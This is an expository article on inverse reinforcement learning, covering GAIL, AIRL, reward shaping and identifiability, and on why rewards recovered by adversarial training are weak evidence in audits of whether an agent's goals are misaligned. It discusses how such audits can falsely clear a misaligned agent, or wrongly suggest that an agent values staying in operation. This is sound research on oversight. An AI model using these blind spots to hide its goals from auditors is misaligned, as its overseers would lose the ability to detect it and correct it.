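# Failure modes of adversarially learned rewards as evidence about an agent's goals

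## Reading an agent's goals from an adversarially learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It searches for a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, under which the agent's recorded behaviour would make sense. Adversarial methods find the reward by training two models against each other, one to copy the agent and one to tell the copy from the original. Researchers built these methods mainly to teach robots and simulated bodies from demonstrations, so that engineers would not have to write a reward by hand. An auditor who doubts an agent's goals could also treat the learned reward as evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

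### States, actions and rewards

IRL takes its vocabulary from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. A state is the situation the agent faces, and an action is something it can do in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The policy fully describes the agent's behavior but not the reasons for it.

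*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), for example, modelled city driving this way. In its map of Pittsburgh, the states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were more than 900,000 transitions at intersections. The dynamics were trivial, since a driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. The reward was negative and covered whatever drivers trade off, such as time, fuel and stress.

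Most agents have to look more than one step ahead. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so the return from a course of action is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an optimal policy as one that attains the highest possible expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for such a policy with the reward given, while IRL infers the reward from behaviour. Kang (2026) stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the data for IRL consist of states, actions and next states, and never include the reward.

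### From behaviour back to a reward

An agent's behaviour does not determine its reward uniquely. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any record. Gleave and Toyer separate harmless differences between candidate rewards, such as scale, from differences that change which policy is optimal. The change may appear only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Those states may not matter to a designer who wants a robot to repeat a demonstration, but they matter a great deal to an auditor, who often worries about what the agent would do somewhere new.

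Real agents also make mistakes, and a driver who once missed an exit isn't perfectly optimal under any sensible reward. Ziebart and colleagues handled both problems with the principle of maximum entropy, which chooses, among all the probability distributions that fit the data, the one that assumes the least beyond the data. For driving, this makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route whose reward is higher by 2 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

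Later work moved the rule from whole routes to single actions:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state, and Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows it. An agent that follows this rule maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The change matters when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can reach a reward of 1 safely but slowly, or take a gamble with even odds of gaining 1 or losing 100. If the agent discounts delayed rewards heavily enough, the route formula predicts that it will gamble, because the formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent could choose for a small penalty.

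An auditor should be wary of the entropy bonus because it lets the model attribute bad actions to random error. Suppose an agent skips a safety check one time in fifty, and nothing in the recorded state distinguishes that occasion from the others. The model gives skipping a Q about 3.9 lower than checking and treats the skipped check as an error. It may have been one, or the agent may have had a reason that the record omits. Kang proves that an auditor cannot tell which from the log. Econometricians have long used a model in which the agent responds to shocks to its payoffs that the observer cannot see, and with matched settings that model produces exactly the same behaviour as the entropy model.

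The approach can still produce a reward that people can read. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. The learned reward expressed turns and road types as equivalent seconds of driving. On trips not used in training, the model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed the fastest route. The reward was readable because it was a weighted sum of 22 hand-chosen road features. Adversarial methods usually replace such a list with a neural network, which can represent far more rewards but is much harder to read.

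### One round of adversarial training

Many older IRL methods were slow because they had to solve a reinforcement-learning problem again after each adjustment to the reward, just to see what behaviour the new reward would produce. Adversarial methods improve the reward and the policy in alternation instead, a few steps at a time. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images, say, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In the IRL version the generator is a policy, the imitator. The "real" data are the recorded behaviour of the agent under study, here the audited agent; the imitation literature calls it the expert. One round goes like this:

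1. The imitator acts in the environment, and the program records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. The discriminator trains as a classifier on these records mixed with the audited agent's. For each state and action it outputs a probability D that the audited agent was the source.
3. The program converts D into a reward. A common conversion is log D − log(1 − D), which turns an output of 0.9 into a reward of about 2.2, 0.5 into 0, and 0.1 into about −2.2.
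4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the imitator to collect more of this reward, which pushes it towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the audited agent's.

The next round starts with a slightly better imitator. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) uses the same four steps in the same order, so the basic cycle is still in use. The cycle takes many rounds even on easy problems. In the example from *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the open-source library imitation, the task is to balance a pole on a cart. The example uses at least 60 recorded episodes and updates the discriminator 16 times per round, and a comment in the code recommends two million steps of practice for the imitator to match the expert.

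The reward in step 3 reflects how the audited agent differs from that round's imitator, so it changes whenever the imitator improves.

### How GAIL and AIRL differ

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL to imitate an expert without first recovering a reward. Ho and Ermon questioned the need to learn a cost function, which does not directly yield actions, when the aim is to act like the expert. GAIL's discriminator can be any classifier, and its output is a temporary signal for training the policy that the method produces. On most of the simulated-robot tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a simulated humanoid it equalled the expert with every amount of data tested.

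Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to deliver a reward as well. They gave the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state and π is the imitator's own action probability, which the program can calculate. Training adjusts g and h. The h terms are meant to absorb reward shaping (changes to a reward that don't affect the optimal policy), so g should hold the goal itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes g after training as the recovered reward. The imitation library likewise separates the reward that trains the imitator from an "unshaped" one for later use. Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

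*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes imitation learning, which concerns how an expert acts, from IRL, which concerns why, and classifies GAIL as imitation. How well a method copies the expert does not show which kind it is. When Fu and colleagues compared GAIL with AIRL, an IRL method, on standard tasks, a simulated four-legged "ant" scored 1,359 with GAIL and 1,239 with AIRL, against 1,538 for the expert. On a running "half-cheetah", AIRL scored higher, with 1,840 against 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. An auditor who confirms only that the imitator behaves like the audited agent has checked the policy but learned little about the reward.

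The discriminator D is high for the imitator in Ho and Ermon's original version of GAIL, but high for the expert in AIRL. Applying the AIRL conversion to a discriminator that follows the original GAIL convention therefore reverses every inferred preference.

### The reward-based audit

Tests of an agent's outputs show how it behaves on those tests. A correct reward would offer more, since anyone who knows what a competent agent is maximising can predict its conduct in situations that nobody has tried. Fu and colleagues listed inferring an agent's intentions among the reasons to prefer IRL to plain imitation. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, argue for auditing the objectives of language models as a complement to auditing their outputs. With adversarial IRL, a reward-based audit would have five steps:

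1. Record the audited agent's states and actions.
2. Run adversarial IRL on the recording until training settles.
3. Read out the recovered reward, which in AIRL is g.
4. Compare it with the intended reward, the one that expresses what the designers want the agent to pursue.
5. Give a verdict, benign or misaligned.

Published methods differ from this in some ways. Bou and colleagues infer a distribution over possible rewards, and can then train a model on the result to see how it behaves. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to pick out a fine-tuned model's response from among a baseline model's responses. Neither method has an imitator that improves alongside a discriminator. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) refits its discriminator as the policy changes, and restricts it to named properties of a response so that people can inspect the reward.

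Unequal values are not enough to show misalignment in step 4, because two rewards can differ at every state and still make the same behaviour optimal. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines an agent as aligned when its policy is optimal under the human's reward. For an agent that is rational with respect to its own reward, the paper derives the condition that every policy optimal under the agent's reward must also be optimal under the human's. The converse is not sufficient. A reward of zero everywhere makes good policies optimal, but it fails the condition unless the human is equally indifferent, because it makes every other policy optimal too. A looser definition accepts an agent whose policy earns, from every state, at most a small amount ε less than the best possible.

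An audit can make two kinds of error. It can call a misaligned agent benign, which is a false clearance, or call an aligned agent misaligned, which is a false alarm. Brown and colleagues cap the probability of each. They call a false clearance a false positive and a false alarm a false negative, because "positive" in their scheme means that the agent passes; readers used to medical tests may expect the reverse. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A test that failed every agent would never produce a false clearance, but it would be useless. The errors also have different consequences. A false alarm leads to an investigation and perhaps a delay, while a false clearance leads to a misaligned agent being deployed with the audit's approval.

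Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible when the tester can query only the agent's actions. An auditor with a fixed recording has even less information, because the recording covers only the states the agent happened to reach.

### Experts and suspects

Calling the demonstrator an "expert" assumes that it is proficient. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define the expert as one or more proficient agents whose behaviour the learner imitates. Fu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. To match this assumption in their experiments, they trained an expert on a known reward and hid that reward from the algorithm. They could then check the result against the known reward, but an auditor has no known reward to use for this check.

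The assumption that the agent is optimal is less restrictive than it sounds, because "optimal" here means optimal for the agent's own reward, whatever that may be. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal satisfies it as well as a good one does. The bigger problem is how researchers have judged these methods. When the aim is to copy an expert, they measure the imitator's average performance. That average barely changes if the imitator misses a habit that shows up in one episode out of a hundred, even though an auditor may be looking for exactly that habit.

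The agent may also violate the method's mathematical assumptions. The imitation documentation states that the expert policy must be stochastic, but an auditor can't choose the agent's policy, and many controllers are deterministic. An agent with no stable goal poses a different problem, because the algorithm will still return a reward for it.

Even when the agent is competent and suitably random, three kinds of distortion can make the recovered reward differ from the agent's goal. The first is reward shaping. The second is discriminator failure, which includes overfitting, reliance on irrelevant features and unstable training. The third is missing behaviour, which either the imitator dropped or the recording never contained.

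## What the discriminator's output measures during and after training

Even a perfect discriminator trained on unlimited data measures how much more often the audited agent takes an action than the imitator does, not how much the agent values that action. Overfitting and other distortions also affect the output. An auditor therefore has to know what the undistorted output means and how it changes during training.

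### The log density ratio

Let ρ_E(s, a) be the share of the audited agent's experience that consists of taking action a in state s, and ρ_π(s, a) the same share for the imitator. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of data from both, training pushes it to maximise, at each state and action,

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

The derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives

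D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The logit, log D − log(1 − D), then simplifies to log(ρ_E/ρ_π), the log density ratio. It is 0 where the agent and the imitator behave alike, about 0.69 where the agent does something twice as often as the imitator, and about −0.69 where the agent does it half as often. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, also derive the result for unequal samples. If the discriminator sees twice as much data from the agent as from the imitator, every logit rises by about 0.69. An engineer can therefore shift the whole reward by changing the ratio of agent to imitator data in a training batch.

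Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split adversarial imitation into estimating this ratio and then converting it into a reward with a formula. AIRL uses the logit, while GAIL commonly uses −log(1 − D). They had a language model search for better formulas and scored each one by how closely the resulting policy matched the demonstrations. This criterion is sensible for imitation, but it selects a formula for its effect on training and gives no reason to think that the resulting values describe what the agent wants.

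GAIL's main weakness as a source of evidence follows from the ratio. As the imitator improves, ρ_π approaches ρ_E, D approaches 1/2 everywhere, and the reward becomes a constant. Fu and colleagues called GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. If an auditor reads the reward after the imitation is perfect, the agent will appear to have no preferences.

### What AIRL keeps

AIRL avoids the flattening by building the imitator's own action probability into the discriminator. From D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)) it follows that 1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), so the logit is f − log π(a|s). In a problem with only one state, the density ratio is simply π_E(a|s)/π(a|s), where π_E is the audited agent's policy. The optimal discriminator therefore satisfies

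f − log π(a|s) = log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The imitator's term cancels, which leaves f = log π_E(a|s). When the imitator matches the expert perfectly, D is still 1/2, but f keeps its values. The imitator's training reward, f − log π, goes to zero. An auditor who saves this reward from an AIRL run, rather than f or the g inside it, therefore gets the same flat signal as from GAIL.

The logarithm of the policy has another name in reinforcement learning. Taking logs of the entropy model's formula for the policy gives

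log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the advantage, Q − V, measures how good an action is relative to that value. Fu and colleagues point out that the advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, but that it contains reward shaping and so mixes the goal with the dynamics.

This makes f stable but not very informative on its own. It is the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities, which an auditor could estimate by counting when there are few states and plenty of data. To learn about the agent's goals, the auditor also needs to split f into g and the shaping terms.

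### A worked example

Suppose the audited agent repeatedly faces the same situation, running a safety check 90% of the time and skipping it otherwise. The table shows what ideal discriminators would output against four imitators. Each cell lists the value for checking, then the value for skipping.

| Imitator's policy | D | GAIL logit | AIRL's f | New policy trained on the GAIL logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
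| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.643 / 0.167 | 0.588 / −1.609 | −0.105 / −2.303 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.514 / 0.400 | 0.057 / −0.405 | −0.105 / −2.303 | 0.61 / 0.39 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0 / 0 | −0.105 / −2.303 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.481 / 0.769 | −0.075 / 1.204 | −0.105 / −2.303 | 0.22 / 0.78 |

The last column assumes that someone freezes the GAIL logit and trains a new policy on it with the usual entropy bonus, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the imitator is uniform when the logit is frozen, the new policy matches the expert exactly, because a uniform baseline subtracts the same amount from both actions. A better imitator yields a worse frozen reward, and when the imitator matches the expert perfectly, the new policy chooses each action with probability one half.

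The imitator in the bottom row checks more often than the agent does, so skipping gets the higher reward. An auditor who stopped the run at this point would conclude that the agent prefers to skip, even though it checks 90% of the time. AIRL's optimal f is the same in every row, and a new policy trained on it would also check 90% of the time.

### When f is still unfinished

The constancy of f depends on there being only one state. With many states, as Arenz and Neumann show, the optimal value is

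f = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

The extra term compares how often the agent and the imitator visit the state. If the agent reaches a state four times as often as the imitator, f is 1.39 higher for every action there. The gap between checking and skipping stays at 2.197, so the extra term doesn't affect comparisons between actions in the same state, but it can distort comparisons between states. f is higher in this state partly because the imitator has not yet learned to reach it as often, and the extra term disappears only once the two visit the state equally often.

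Arenz and Neumann also re-examined Fu and colleagues' original justification for AIRL, which tied it to maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the reward under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. Fu and colleagues argued that the discriminator's gradient, the direction in which each update moves f, equals the maximum-likelihood gradient whenever the imitator is optimal for the current reward. Arenz and Neumann found that the imitator must also already match the demonstrations. The likelihood gradient contrasts the agent's data with the behaviour of a policy that is optimal for the current reward. AIRL replaces that behaviour with a reweighted mixture of the agent's and the imitator's data, and the weights are correct only once the imitator matches the demonstrations. An auditor therefore can't treat f from the middle of a run as a rough version of the maximum-likelihood reward.

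They do not conclude that AIRL is unsound. In their alternative derivation, AIRL's objective includes a penalty for moving away from the policy on which the discriminator was last trained, so AIRL is not really an adversarial method. With that penalty, any policy that improves the objective also brings the imitator's behaviour closer to the agent's, however large the update, whereas standard adversarial methods have convergence guarantees only for small updates.

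This is a real advantage, but a limited one for an auditor. The proof assumes an optimal discriminator at every step, which Arenz and Neumann themselves call a very strong assumption. It also guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, and which may not be a perfect match. If training converges to an imperfect match, the state-visit term can remain in f.

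### Why the stopping point matters

In practice the discriminator is never optimal, and training runs rarely settle smoothly. One cause is that the GAIL reward is correct only for the imitator that produced it. In the worked example, an imitator that optimises the reward too greedily, with no entropy bonus, would go straight from checking half the time to checking every time. The next discriminator would then heavily reward skipping, and the imitator would swing back. Small policy updates limit these swings but slow training.

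A discriminator that is too accurate also causes problems. Early in training it can often tell the imitator's clumsy behaviour from the agent's almost perfectly, so D is close to 0 for everything the imitator does. Under −log(1 − D), an action with D = 0.01 earns 0.010 and one with D = 0.001 earns 0.001, a tiny difference even though the first has ten times the odds of coming from the agent. The logit gives more distinct values, −4.6 and −6.9, but when the agent and the imitator never visit the same states, these values depend mostly on how the network extrapolates. Arenz and Neumann saw this problem in their offline algorithm, which relies on many discriminator updates in a row. With the settings they had chosen, it failed to learn at all from a randomly initialised policy. They expected this, because a discriminator trained for long on data that don't overlap tends to form a sharp boundary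 with no useful slope on either side.

The same formula also causes problems at the other end of the scale, because −log(1 − D) grows without limit as D approaches 1. The reward is 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 6.9 at D = 0.999. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe how an overconfident discriminator can give near-perfect scores to poor behaviour early in training, which produces reward spikes and erratic updates. One remedy, called CREDO, clips the outliers. This helps the imitator, but it also cuts off high rewards that reflect strong preferences the agent really has.

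Even a run that reaches the perfect match may not stay there. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) modelled the training of GAIL's policy and discriminator as a dynamical system. They proved that the perfect match is not an equilibrium when the objective includes an entropy bonus. At the match the discriminator's reward is flat, so only the entropy bonus still changes the policy, making the imitator's behaviour more random. Removing the bonus restores the equilibrium, but they consider the bonus essential for exploration and for preventing overfitting.

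In the safety-check example, with the logit as the reward and an entropy weight of 0.1, the reward and the entropy bonus balance when the imitator checks about 88% of the time. The logit is then 0.022 for checking and −0.178 for skipping. Checking correctly gets the higher reward, but the gap is only about an eleventh of the gap in f, and its size depends on the entropy weight that the engineer chose.

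Luo and colleagues propose a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, to damp the oscillation. On five simulated-robot tasks with four demonstrations each, it sped up convergence and reduced the swings in performance. Their proof of stability covers only a simplified version in which each episode lasts one step. The regulariser has a drawback for auditors, because it works partly by pulling D towards 1/2, which also flattens the reward.

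Stable training does not guarantee good imitation. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, GAIL trained stably with discriminator accuracy barely above chance, but the imitator still played badly. Two auditors who stop the same GAIL run at different rounds can infer different or even opposite preferences from it, and the loss curve may not show which inference is better.

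### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, and most implementations give zero reward after the end. Since the discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1, the reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every extra step raises the agent's total reward. The alternative, log D, is always negative, so every extra step lowers it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these signs can determine what the imitator learns, regardless of the demonstrations.

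One experiment used no demonstrations. The discriminator's output, D, was fixed at 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was a constant 0.69 per step. A policy trained on this reward in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, reached about a third of the expert's score. It did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. The policy could learn from a constant reward because the robot collects more of it the longer it stays upright.

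The same formula rewards delay in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal, while an imitator that steps back once goes start, middle, start, middle, goal. The first move makes up half of the steps in both records, so its D is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the imitator's, so its D is 2/3. The backward move never appears in the expert's record and earns 0. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69 for the first move and 1.10 for the last. At a discount factor of 0.99, the imitator earns about 2.44 by taking the route with the loop and about 1.78 by copying the expert exactly.

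The same thing happened on a larger scale with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. With −log(1 − D) and no special treatment of episode endings, the policy failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

The AIRL formula can take either sign, but it can still favour shorter or longer episodes. Early in training, most of the imitator's behaviour is easy to spot, so most logits are negative and the imitator may learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. AIRL's f can also penalise every step when the set of actions is discrete, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Adding the entropy bonus back into the training objective offsets this penalty. A shift in the data mix that adds 0.69 to every logit changes nothing when all episodes have the same length, but it rewards survival when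 lengths vary.

An auditor could easily mistake any of these effects for a goal. The reward −log(1 − D) can make an agent that only wants to finish its task look as if it values staying in operation, a trait safety auditors look for, while log D can make an agent that would keep working look eager to stop. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by adding an explicit state for the end of an episode and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it, so that the demonstrations determine whether ending is good or bad. Without such a correction, an auditor should not infer anything about survival or speed from the sign of the reward.

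### Keeping the game stable in language models

Researchers have recently applied adversarial training to language models, using written answers as demonstrations, and have run into the same problems. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a policy to answer questions and a critic to distinguish the policy's answers from an expert's. A critic that judges one answer at a time ends up guessing once the policy is as good as the expert, which is the same flattening seen in GAIL. Their method, RARO, shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question side by side, and lets it declare a tie.

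RARO also keeps a replay buffer, a store of the policy's past answers, and draws half of the critic's comparisons from it. Without the buffer, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, reusing old ones once the critic no longer detected them. The critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually judged every comparison a tie. On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method and 35.4% without the buffer. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged answers singly and 38.6% when it had no tie option.

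These devices change what the critic's output means. A discriminator trained with a replay buffer compares the agent with a blend of past and present imitators. In the safety-check example, an even blend of the uniform imitator and the perfect copy checks 70% of the time, so the logits after a perfect match would be 0.251 and −1.099 instead of both being 0. The signal survives, but its size depends on which imitators came before. With the tie option, the critic in the run that Cai and colleagues plot settled into outputting a tie about 70% of the time, and an auditor cannot rank the two answers from a tie.

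In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train the discriminator for 250 steps before the policy begins to learn. They change the labels, counting policy answers that agree with the expert's final answer as positive examples alongside the expert's own. The logit then compares two constructed sets of answers rather than the expert with the policy. They also found that more detailed rewards were less stable. On school mathematics problems, one model reached 85.8% accuracy when the reward scored only the end of each answer, and 38.4% when it scored each of the tokens, or word fragments, that the model writes one at a time. An auditor would most like to read the token-by-token reward, since it can show where in an answer the reasoning went wrong.

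Stability also varies with the task. RARO trained smoothly on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics, but on poetry, which has no answer key, the policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated. Cai and colleagues warn that the critic may prefer very different answers at different training steps, and they do not settle how much of the oscillation comes from real ambiguity about what makes a good poem.

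## How reward shaping lets different goals explain the same behaviour

Even when AIRL matches the agent's behaviour perfectly, an auditor can learn only the agent's action probabilities from its f, and many different rewards lead to the same probabilities. Most of these rewards differ by reward shaping, a technique engineers use to make agents learn faster.

### Why shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged

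An agent that earns a reward only at a distant goal learns slowly, because it gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer. Engineers often add small rewards for progress, but these can backfire. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, because it was rewarded while approaching the goal and was not penalised while moving away.

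Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, they give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this term to the reward for every move:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty of roughly the same size. Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original for any potential function Φ. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive constant can alter the optimal policy.

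The proof that shaping is harmless comes from adding up the bonuses. Over N steps, with discounting, they total

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. A policy that falls short of the best under one reward therefore falls short by the same amount under the other.

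Tasks that end need more care, because the agent's choices affect where it finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end the episode in a state with a reward of 100 or in one with no reward. The potential is 10 at the first and 1,000 at the second. With γ at 0.9, the shaped reward is 109 for the first and 900 for the second, so the agent chooses the state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes the problem. In AIRL, the function h takes the place of the potential Φ, and a neural network will not output zero at those states unless an engineer forces it to. Without that constraint, f and g can favour different behaviour.

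### One record, two goals

Suppose an agent keeps returning to a state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. Both A and B lead back to S. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward is shaped with a potential Φ that is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a at S | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
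| Action b at S | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving A | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Leaving B | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always chooses *a* earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on under the true reward, for a discounted total of about 4.74. Under the shaped reward it earns 0.9, 0, 0.9, 0 and so on, for the same total. Always choosing *b* earns nothing under either. Since *a* is the better choice under both rewards, no recording of the agent in this environment could show which one it has.

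If the two destinations are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the true reward favours b, which is now worth 4.74. The shaped reward, read as a function of state and action, still gives 0.9 for a at S and 0 for everything else. A new policy trained on it would still choose a and receive no true reward. An auditor who read this shaped reward would report that the agent prefers action a, when its goal is to reach A.

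Fu and colleagues explain why this happens. A reward that depends only on the state and action has no input for the next state, so it assigns the bonus for reaching A to whichever action led there during training. If the reward also takes the next state as an input, the bonus can depend on the destination, and b earns 0.9 after the swap. However, a network trained before the swap has no training examples of b leading to A, so its output for that move is an extrapolation.

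### What one environment can reveal

The 1999 theorem concerns agents that maximise only their return, while adversarial IRL usually assumes that the agent also receives an entropy bonus. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding theorem for agents with the bonus. Shaping the reward leaves such an agent's policy unchanged, and in a given environment no other kind of reward change does.

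Their proof relies on a result from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose an auditor knows an agent's policy exactly, along with the dynamics, the discount factor and the weight of the entropy bonus, here set to 1. Choose any function v that gives each state a number. The reward

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

then produces exactly that policy, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The function v turns out to be the agent's value function under this reward, and the policy places no restriction on it.

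We get the same answer by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy has only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 10 free numbers in the reward, one per state, which are the values of v.

In the S-A-B environment, an agent with this entropy bonus chooses a about 71% of the time. The reward consists of four numbers, and the policy supplies one equation:

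[r(S, a) + 0.9 r(A)] − [r(S, b) + 0.9 r(B)] = log(0.711/0.289) = 0.9

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for leaving A and B. The left side compares a round trip through A with a round trip through B. The true reward satisfies the equation by assigning 1 to leaving A, and the shaped reward by assigning 0.9 to action a. A reward of 1.8 for action a and −1 for leaving A also satisfies it, and describes an agent that dislikes A but likes action a enough to tolerate A. An auditor can compare whole routes with the same length, start and end, because shaping adds the same amount to each. The auditor cannot tell from the policy where along a route the agent gets its reward.

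An agent without the entropy bonus reveals even less. It would choose action a every time, so its choices would show only that the left side of the equation is not negative, and not whether it is 0.9 or 9,000.

If v is zero everywhere in Cao and colleagues' formula, the reward is log π(a|s), which is the f that AIRL converges to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a myopic reward, because every state then has a value of zero and the agent gains nothing by looking ahead. In the example, the reward is −0.34 for a, −1.24 for b and 0 for leaving either state. Every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability has a myopic explanation, including one that carries out a long-term plan. So even if immediate preferences fit an agent's behaviour perfectly, that is no evidence that the agent lacks long-term goals. Cao and colleagues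 point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic agent.

A known deadline can rule out some explanations. Suppose the agent knows that the episode will end right after its next action at S, so it will never collect the payment for leaving A. If it wants that payment, it has no reason to prefer either action and chooses each half the time. If it likes action a itself, it still chooses that action 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour at each distance from a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reward doesn't change over time, that the auditor knows the payoff at the end, and that the agent's possible routes are varied enough.

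The S-A-B environment does not meet the last condition, because the agent always alternates between S and one of the other two states. Adding a constant c to both rewards at S and subtracting c/γ from the rewards for leaving A and B never changes its choices. Behaviour under a deadline can still show whether the agent likes taking action a or wants to reach A, even though it can't determine the whole reward. For agents without a deadline, Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under a second discount factor, or under sufficiently different dynamics, also determines the reward up to a constant.

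### Situations the agent never reaches

These results assume that the auditor sees the agent act in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour drop that assumption and also allow continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles. They consider an agent with an entropy bonus, a fixed number of steps, and fixed dynamics and starting conditions. In this setting, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by arbitrary changes in situations that the agent reaches with probability zero.

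Because the entropy bonus gives every available action some probability, "probability zero" in this theorem means that the agent can't reach a state from its starting conditions, not just that it prefers to avoid it. Suppose an auditor observes a warehouse robot while the door to the street is locked. A reward of 1,000 for being in the street and a reward of −1,000 fit the recording equally well, and the difference affects the robot's behaviour only if someone leaves the door open. A neural network will still output a reward for the street, with no indication that it is a guess.

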